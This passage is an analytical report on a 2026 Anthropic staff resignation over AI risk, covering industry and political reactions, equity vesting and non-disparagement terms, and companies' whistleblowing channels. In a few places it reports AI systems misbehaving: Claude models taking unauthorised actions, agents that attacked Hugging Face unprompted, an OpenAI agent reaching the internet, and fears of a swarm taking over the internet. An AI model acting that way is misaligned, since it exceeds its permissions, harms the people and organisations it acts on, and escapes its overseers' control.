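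Journalists sometimes got basic facts wrong. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced Coxon as a former safety researcher, which was not his job. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objected to worse errors. He wrote that people had spread false figures for how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, called him an entry-level employee, and, without real evidence, portrayed him as a Democratic operative.

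Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to describe what staff at the two companies believe. He did not think this made Coxon an authority on whether AI would kill everyone, and he rejected the prediction that it would.

### The colleagues who backed him

Three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic soon supported Coxon publicly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, replied with his own estimate of extinction risk. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", Lichtenberg reports.

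Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, gave the fullest statement. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the most senior employees are the most worried. Nolan reports him as saying that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

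Hubinger confirmed the danger but didn't accept that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Coxon hadn't alleged a specific breach of safety rules, so none of the three confirmed one.

At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", and two safety employees said in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down. The companies' official replies were much blander. Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news organisations, according to paddo.

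### Amodei's reply

On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons for this view, and neither was the resignation. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face and called them a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

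He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which it could take alone.

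Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. He described the evaluators' job as checking and reporting, so Anthropic would keep the final decision that Coxon thought no private company should make. For these reasons, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

If the evaluators have the access Amodei promised, they can report a problem without giving up a career, and outsiders no longer have to depend entirely on employees who resign. How much this helps will depend on what the evaluators can publish.

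In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the company in front, even if its chief executive was sincere.

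### What politicians did

Politicians also reacted quickly. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg found that no earlier warning from AI company staff had drawn such an immediate response from both main American parties.

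On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Companies would have to pause their most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

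The bill had little chance in a Congress controlled by Republicans, who had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump was also resisting calls for more oversight, including those from Amodei, Altman and Musk. There was no sign by early December that the bill had come to a vote.

*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Walker, 2026) reported Sanders's proposal on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation did not give him the idea. Coxon's posts may have won the proposal more attention and supporters.

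Some of those supporters were current employees of AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that might go extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Both went much further than July's Pacing the Frontier letter, and they also had less protection because their employers had not endorsed this bill.

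The federal government took some steps that autumn without passing a law. Amodei later wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended measures similar to his embedded evaluators, and that the administration had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither he nor the White House appears to have credited Coxon.

### What was already under way

Much of what followed Coxon's resignation had begun before it.

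| After 8 September 2026 | Before 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei calls for slower progress (12 September) | Amodei signs the staff letter on pacing (July) |
| Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators (12 September) | The evaluator METR publishes an investigation of the Hugging Face attack (26 August) |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training after an agent reaches the internet (20 September) | OpenAI discloses an earlier two-week training pause (18 August) |
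| Sanders and Casar present their bill (23 September) | Sanders proposes a superintelligence ban (3 September) |
| Anthropic announces a training delay and moves over 100 technical staff (30 November) | Anthropic pauses some training and moves about 150 engineers (by 1 September) |

Earlier, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet defined security standards before returning to its previous work.

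By 2 September, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing over which of them cared more about safety, according to Fortune (2026). They also kept competing to build better models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access to its most sensitive work is the strongest candidate for a change that Coxon helped bring about, because it came four days after he resigned. But four days is very little time to agree to such access, so Anthropic had probably been considering the idea for longer. His resignation may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to make it. Anthropic's internal drafts from August would show whether they already included the promise.

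### The November training delay

Amodei announced a further step on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work.

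Anthropic is delaying one training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used its model to estimate that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

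Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right. Anthropic might lose a large part of its lead over OpenAI by waiting six weeks, which would make the delay good evidence that its leaders are sincere. The delay could still make almost no difference to when the world faces a dangerous model.

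Another of Anthropic's measures could do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that continuing this practice while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the same milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively.

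Amodei also moved closer to one of Coxon's demands. In September he had offered evaluators who could check and report, but in Part 2 he argued that the government should be able to block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He still rejected a pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's group wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, because it thought making the risk very small would take many years.

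A passage in the essay helps explain why Anthropic might respond to a resignation. Amodei wrote that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he said, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. A company normally can't tell why a candidate went elsewhere, so the effect depends on candidates stating their reason.

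Amodei has an interest in believing this, and he gave no figures. But if he is right, Anthropic relies on its reputation for caution to recruit people, and a public resignation over safety threatens that reputation. Anthropic would then have had a stronger commercial reason to answer Coxon than a company that recruits mainly with money would.

### Why February's resignations had less effect

Sharma's job was more senior than Coxon's and more relevant to safety, but his post got less than a hundredth as many views. The public anxiety that Lambert described probably explains part of the difference. In February a warning about losing control of AI was still a prediction, but by September AI agents had attacked a real company without anyone telling them to.

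Coxon also gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story, which appeared 18 minutes before his first post. Lambert suspects that Coxon told AI safety campaigners in advance too, and considers this normal practice. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day, whether by coincidence or design. But advance publicity can't fully explain the response to Coxon, because Hitzig had an essay in the New York Times and got no comparable response.

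The content of the warnings probably also mattered. Lambert argues that fear is the simplest story to tell, and Coxon told people that AI might kill them by 2030. Hitzig's warning about advertising was easier to check but much less frightening. However, Lichtenberg considers Leike's message nearly identical to Coxon's, and it drew 6.1 million views in 2024.

In paddo's view, support from colleagues who were still employed was decisive. He borrows the term "preference cascade" from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In a preference cascade, people who have hidden an opinion because they think they are alone or fear the consequences begin to voice it, and each one who speaks makes it easier for the next. Coxon had said that his colleagues were privately afraid, and within hours some of them publicly agreed.

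The timing is consistent with this. Based on the times encoded in X's post ID numbers, Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, Benton after three and a half hours, and Marks after a little over six. All three posted while the news was spreading overnight. A researcher would need hourly view counts to check whether views sped up after each reply and estimate how much the replies contributed.

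Their effect on Anthropic's response is easier to see. The company had answered Sharma partly by explaining that he wasn't as senior as people thought. It could have said the same of Coxon, who had been there for four months and didn't work on safety, but that would have convinced few people once the head of alignment science had agreed with him about the danger. But Amodei might have agreed with Coxon anyway, since he had also signed the July letter and could hardly call the worry absurd.

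Coxon wrote that people inside the industry believed AI could kill everyone, and any of them could say whether they believed this. Sharma's letter contained no clear claim for his colleagues to confirm, so they couldn't have helped him in the same way.

With so few cases, nobody can separate these causes properly. Most likely, the summer's incidents gave Coxon a large audience, and his colleagues Hubinger, Marks and Benton made him hard to dismiss. They could do so only because they still worked at Anthropic. If they had already resigned, the company could have described all four as former employees who no longer knew what was happening inside.

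## How pay and contracts affect leaving and speaking

AI companies pay staff largely in shares, so the conditions attached to those shares affect whether staff leave or speak up. When Jacob Coxon resigned, he lost every share Anthropic had promised him. The three colleagues who publicly supported him kept their jobs, but they would probably have lost shares too if Anthropic had dismissed them.

### What a researcher loses by leaving early

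A new employee's shares usually vest over about four years. Many companies also set a minimum period, called a cliff, before any shares vest. At the end of that period, she receives all the shares she has built up so far, but if she leaves even a day earlier, she gets none.

Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's shares are worth $2.4 million over four years, or $50,000 for each month she works. The table shows what she loses by resigning two months before her first vesting date, and what she would lose if her shares vested monthly with no cliff.

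| Cliff | She leaves after | Shares she would have received by staying two more months | Part of that for work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 10 months | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| 6 months | 4 months | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| None | Any month | $100,000 | $0 |

In every case she also gives up the rest of the four-year grant, but she hasn't yet done the work for that part. The cliff matters because it withholds pay for months she has already worked. Under a 12-month cliff, if she decides in her tenth month that her employer is reckless, she loses $600,000 by leaving then instead of staying until her twelfth.

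If the share price rises, a researcher who resigns can give up far more than the company promised when it hired her. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion early in 2026 and later at $900 billion. If the share price rose in proportion, a grant worth $2.4 million at the first valuation would be worth about $6.2 million at the second.

Companies have been shortening the vesting cliff to compete for recruits. OpenAI cut its cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). The company expected to spend $6 billion on share-based pay that year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff the change should encourage new employees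 to take risks without fear of being dismissed before receiving their first shares. Simo presumably meant bold projects, but objecting to a release is also a risk for a new employee.

Retention pay, a bonus that staff receive only if they stay until set dates, has a similar effect to vesting. In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 employees, including safety staff, special awards paid in instalments over two years.

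### Shares that nobody can sell yet

Staff at a private company can usually sell their vested shares only when the company arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from current and sometimes former employees. Staff may owe tax on the shares before any sale. Wilson cites an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold $14 billion of shares this way over five years. OpenAI held at least eight such sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion.

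Selling shares could make someone more or less likely to leave. A researcher who has made $2 million this way can afford to resign on principle. But a company may also allow these sales to keep people who would otherwise leave, frustrated that they can't spend their wealth. Some staff prefer to wait before selling. In Anthropic's 2026 tender, employees offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). They may have expected the price to rise. Until they sell, they could lose money if the public turns against the company.

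Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 of shares that he couldn't sell until after the company listed on a stock exchange. He still told former colleagues publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued, and advised them to sell when they could. He says in *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) that the shares are a huge proportion of his net worth and that he worries about them. Ho's complaint was about money, not safety, and he was starting his own business. But his case shows that a large unsold holding doesn't always keep a former employee quiet. Under OpenAI's old rule that no shares vested until an employee had worked there for 12 months, he would have left without any, or perhaps stayed another four months.

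### Keeping people, and silencing them

A contract can keep an employee in her job, or stop her from speaking out while she works there or after she leaves. The same clause may do more than one of these things, and companies usually defend it only as a way to retain staff.

Hirschman (1970) explained that an organisation that can impose heavy penalties for leaving also weakens its members' objections, because it protects itself against the threat to leave, one of their strongest means of influence (pp. 96–97). Members may not even make the threat, for fear that the organisation will punish it as severely as leaving.

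The researcher in her tenth month would lose $600,000 by resigning, and her manager knows this, so he can safely ignore a threat to quit until the vesting date has passed. His threat to dismiss her has also become stronger, because she would lose the same $600,000. Gehlbach's exit tax covers only the penalty for resigning, but unvested shares penalise dismissal as well, which gives staff a reason to avoid annoying anyone.

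| Contract term | Does it keep people? | Does it silence those who stay? | Does it silence those who go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | Yes, especially just before a vesting date | Somewhat, because dismissal would cost them the shares | No, they have already lost the shares |
| Vested shares that depend on not criticising the company | Hardly, since a leaver who signs keeps everything | Not directly | Yes, for as long as the ban lasts |
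| Vested shares that they can't yet sell | Hardly | Slightly, because bad publicity could lower the price | Slightly, for the same reason |
| Ban on joining a competitor | Yes, if they want to stay in the industry | Somewhat, because a threat to leave is less credible | No, unless it keeps them on the payroll |

Silencing people who leave also affects the staff who remain. If a colleague can't explain why she resigned, remaining staff can't tell whether she found something alarming or just wanted a change, and they may never learn that others shared their doubts.

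### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI used the second kind of term in the table for about five years. On 17 May 2024, days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), which revealed that departing employees had been signing an agreement never to criticise OpenAI or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares, which were often worth millions of dollars.

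Non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal confidential information, are common in Silicon Valley. Non-disparagement agreements go further, because they also cover criticism based on public facts. The most unusual part of OpenAI's agreement was that it let leavers keep shares they had already earned in return for promising not to criticise the company, whereas employers often pay extra for such a promise.

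Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left that April. He believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and Time put the amount at about $2 million. He said at the time that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he didn't yet know what he would say. He also said he wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

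His refusal is a good example of a costly signal, because what he was willing to lose is the best measure of how strongly he felt. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares, including those of people who hadn't signed, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

OpenAI first responded to the article by saying it had never cancelled a former employee's vested shares and never would. The next day Sam Altman apologised for the provision, said he hadn't known about it, and promised to change the paperwork.

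On 22 May Vox published internal documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the papers that set up OpenAI's shareholding company in April 2023. Under them, a leaver would lose her vested shares if she didn't sign a release within 60 days, and the company could reduce a dismissed employee's shares to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. He had himself signed a letter telling leavers they would lose their shares if they didn't sign. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures prove only that the two men could have known.

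The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, they had seven days to do so. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most departing employees gave in. One man hired a lawyer and refused. OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his shares, but told him he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed. That would have left him with shares he had no practical way to sell, while Altman could still truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares.

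After its first apology, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the old ones, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of former employees, so some remained bound.

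Twelve days later, seven former OpenAI employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter, and two of them still withheld their names. The affair also means that outsiders can infer very little from the silence of anyone who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024.

The dispute over what Altman knew continued in April 2025, when twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit terms. Markov isn't a neutral witness, since by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but lying in a court declaration carries penalties that lying in an interview doesn't.

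### The complaint to the securities regulator

By July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC regulates investment and pays rewards to people who report breaches of its rules. A letter of 1 July to the SEC's chair urged it to act, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

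Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs* reports that the whistleblowers accused OpenAI of making employees give up their right to such rewards, and wanted the SEC to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also asked the SEC to check the company's current practice, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024). The alleged terms could have discouraged employees from going to the government, whereas the non-disparagement clause Piper had exposed mainly stops them from talking to the public.

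Senator Charles Grassley took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had let them. He wanted answers by 15 August. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements, so the complaint's main visible result was political attention.

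### Terms at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on an online forum that the company had never tied them to vested shares, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had begun removing them in June, after the OpenAI scandal, because they conflicted with its mission. He added that people who had signed the terms were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

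That October Anthropic added a promise to its scaling policy that such clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that the clauses exist. The promise still allows clauses that forbid other criticism, so a former employee might have to decide whether a complaint about, say, the chief executive's honesty counts as a safety concern.

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have made a comparable public statement about criticism by former staff. The main dispute there is about non-compete periods, during which former employees may not work for a competitor. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of DeepMind's British staff faced bans of six months, and senior researchers up to a year, usually on full pay. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests. California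 law voids most such bans, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't impose them on staff in San Francisco.

Notice periods and non-competes can keep an AI researcher out of the field for a year, which is a long time in AI. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that despairing staff contacted him every week to ask how to escape theirs. These terms don't forbid criticism, but they prevent staff from acting quickly on a threat to join a more careful rival. They also keep people who leave from doing safety work elsewhere for months.

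### The share listings of 2026 and 2027

According to SmartAsset, Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares, and trading began on 19 November. OpenAI's listing is now likely in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so people like Ho will have to wait longer.

While an AI company is private, it can decide who takes part in a tender offer, so former employees need the company to give them a chance to sell their shares. Once it is listed, it can't stop a critic from selling ordinary shares, though staff usually have to wait out a lock-up first, perhaps six months in which existing holders may not sell. During the lock-up, a former employee's wealth depends on a price that changes every day, and she may be more careful than usual about what she says.

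Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, also describes a new way for employees to influence the company. All employees except the co-founders will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

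An employee can use this form of voice without risking her job, but it may not make the company more careful. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas most employees also own ordinary shares. If the trust wanted to delay a profitable model, staff could vote for the delay out of conscience or against it to protect their savings. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the safety-focused directors.

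### Coxon's mixed incentives

Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's vesting cliff is six months, and he left after four. Nobody has published what his shares were worth, but with the illustrative grant used earlier, he would have lost $300,000 by leaving before the cliff, two-thirds of it for work he had already done. Axios wrote that researchers who had previously resigned over safety had presumably done so after their shares vested.

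He could have waited until November, received the shares, and then given the same warning. Even so, he had less to lose than a colleague with three years at Anthropic whose unvested shares had multiplied in value.

Coxon's OpenAI shares may have made it easier to give up his Anthropic shares, since he wasn't left with nothing. They also gave him a reason to be gentler with OpenAI, whose 2023 documents let it choose who could sell in a tender offer. If those clauses still apply, he was criticising a company that could delay his payout. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it didn't expect this to change, but that statement isn't binding.

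### Changes that would keep staff without silencing them

The simplest reform is to let former staff keep their vested shares whatever they say about the company. OpenAI has promised this since 2024, and Anthropic says it has always done this. Vox argued that OpenAI should also promise never to exclude critics from share sales. Such a promise would make it only slightly harder for the company to keep staff, because unvested shares would still give them a reason to stay.

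OpenAI and xAI have tried shorter vesting periods. Staff then lose less money by resigning, so shorter vesting doesn't help keep them, but it reduces their fear of dismissal and makes a threat to leave more credible. It also makes resignations harder for outsiders to interpret. A researcher who leaves two months early under OpenAI's present rules loses only the pay for those two months, so the resignation is weak evidence of conviction.

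Pledging shares to charity is common at Anthropic. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. A pledge reduces what an employee personally gains from a high share price, but it may not make her freer to speak. Suppose she owns $2 million of vested shares and pledges half, and the company matches her gift with $1 million of shares. If a scandal cuts the price by 10 per cent, she loses $100,000 instead of $200,000, but her charities lose $200,000. If she cares as much about the charities as about herself, the matched pledge gives her more reason to protect the price. Letting the charities sell early would largely remove that extra incentive.

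Legal-defence funds lower the risk of speaking without making it harder to leave. The closest precedent is the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig's free representation of the "Right to Warn" group. A permanent fund with lawyers ready to act would have been most useful to the OpenAI leavers who had seven days to sign. Donors could also compensate people for shares they forfeit, as one person offered to try to do for Kokotajlo. That would help people who can't afford to lose their shares, but outsiders would learn less from a resignation if a donor had covered the loss.

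No frontier AI company appears to offer paid leave after resignation so that people can speak freely. DeepMind's non-competes come closest, because staff are paid while they wait to join a competitor. But someone on this kind of leave may still be an employee with a duty of loyalty to the company, so they may have to stay silent during a year of paid leave. A better version would end the employment first, then pay perhaps six months' salary with no limits on criticism or on the next job. For a researcher earning $300,000 a year, that would cost the company $150,000. It would help junior testers most, because they are less likely than famous researchers to have savings or another job offer.

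## Internal channels for raising safety concerns

An employee whose contract leaves her free to speak still needs someone at the company who will act on what she says. Suppose a tester learns that her company skipped a sabotage test on a model due for release next week, and her manager doesn't think it matters. She can bypass him and raise the concern through an internal channel, but who receives it and what they must do about it vary by company.

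### One concern at OpenAI

OpenAI asks employees with a safety concern to try ordinary discussion first, for example in a launch meeting, because judging a safety question usually takes a lot of background knowledge. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance runs the line and can send employees questions through it without learning who they are.

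Anonymity may not protect an employee much. If only four people knew that a test was skipped, her manager can probably guess who reported it. She could leave out the details that identify her, but then the compliance team might not have enough to act on.

OpenAI's compliance team handles a report according to its type. An intentional breach of the company's safety rules counts as misconduct, so an investigator collects documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. Most other worries about a model are "AI Safety Concerns", which OpenAI says it does not handle through a formal investigation. Compliance and subject experts instead check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a tester reports that a manager skipped a safety test by mistake, the report will probably get this weaker review, although the model is just as dangerous as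 if the manager had skipped the test deliberately.

Compliance may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can delay the release, but the tester has no stated right to have her concern sent there.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person who raised it when the review is over, and it doesn't commit to delaying a release in the meantime. If an employee raised a concern one week before a release, a careful three-week review would finish two weeks after the release.

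OpenAI offers no internal appeal if she disagrees with the result. She may go to a regulator, a legislator or California's attorney general without telling the company. She could also use Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts might tell her whether her worry is sound, but OpenAI doesn't have to listen to them.

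OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". If an employee got a bad appraisal two months after raising a concern, she and her manager could easily disagree about whether it was retaliation or performance management. Collecting evidence is also risky, because OpenAI treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct. The company gave a similar reason for firing three safety researchers in October 2026.

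### The same concern at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under the July 2026 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic lets an employee send a report either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The officer approves releases and, without this choice, could end up handling a complaint about his own decision. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. In December 2025 such reports went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower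 Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for better reporting systems.

Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and to correct any breach it confirms, which is more than OpenAI promises for most safety concerns. But this channel covers only breaches. If the scaling policy didn't require the sabotage test, there is no breach to confirm, however dangerous the model. A company that loosens its rules therefore also reduces what staff can report. Jacob Coxon's main worry, that competition would make Anthropic careless later, wasn't about a breach. In March 2026, Anthropic announced that staff could also ask informally whether something might be a violation.

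Anthropic's staff can also reach the board through the company's risk reports, which come out every three to six months. The company asks employees to point out weaknesses in a draft. Their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then, with the approved report, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, so they can tell if the public version leaves out something important. The tester could use this route without accusing anyone of a breach. But the board usually sees the comments only after the two executives have made their decision, and the next report may be months away.

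Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and doesn't appear to have done so since. Its staff can use the helpline in Google's general code of conduct, but outsiders can't see how a safety concern is handled after that. Google DeepMind says it aims to tell the relevant government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but the company makes that decision, so staff can't use this process to raise concerns themselves.

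| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the concern | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Google's general channels; no published safety route |
| Can she be anonymous? | Yes, and Compliance can still reply | Yes | Not published for safety concerns |
| Who examines it | Compliance with subject experts | Anthropic, without naming an investigator | Not published |
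| Who can stop the release | Company leaders or the board's safety committee | The chief executive and the officer, or in some cases the board and trust | Unclear |
| What she hears back | That the review has ended, with no deadline | No promise in the scaling policy | Not published |
| Internal appeal | None offered | None in the scaling policy | Not published |
| Route to the board | If Compliance escalates it | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a confirmed serious risk | Not published |

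### How outsiders rate these arrangements

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). For governance and accountability, they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. A B means a company has defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps in enforcement or openness, and a C means its mechanisms are basic and either unclear or inconsistently applied.

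Three of the four indicators behind this grade are about whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who reported problems. The fourth is the company's legal structure and mission. Each expert decides how to weight the four, so Anthropic's B isn't a grade for its reporting channel alone. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers.

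In the index, the institute called Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute also said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives, and urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group.

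*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar safeguards in the documents of twelve companies. Anthropic scored highest overall, with only 34 per cent. It scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company that copied the best governance practice of each of its rivals would score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by adopting arrangements that others in the industry have already promised.

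AIWI has concentrated on getting companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reported that five of the six companies it targeted had not done so when the campaign began in July 2025. Anthropic still described its policy as non-public in a survey that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). A month later, Anthropic published the part that covers its scaling policy. AIWI credited it with acting without pressure from a scandal or regulators, although a California law requiring internal reporting channels was about to take effect.

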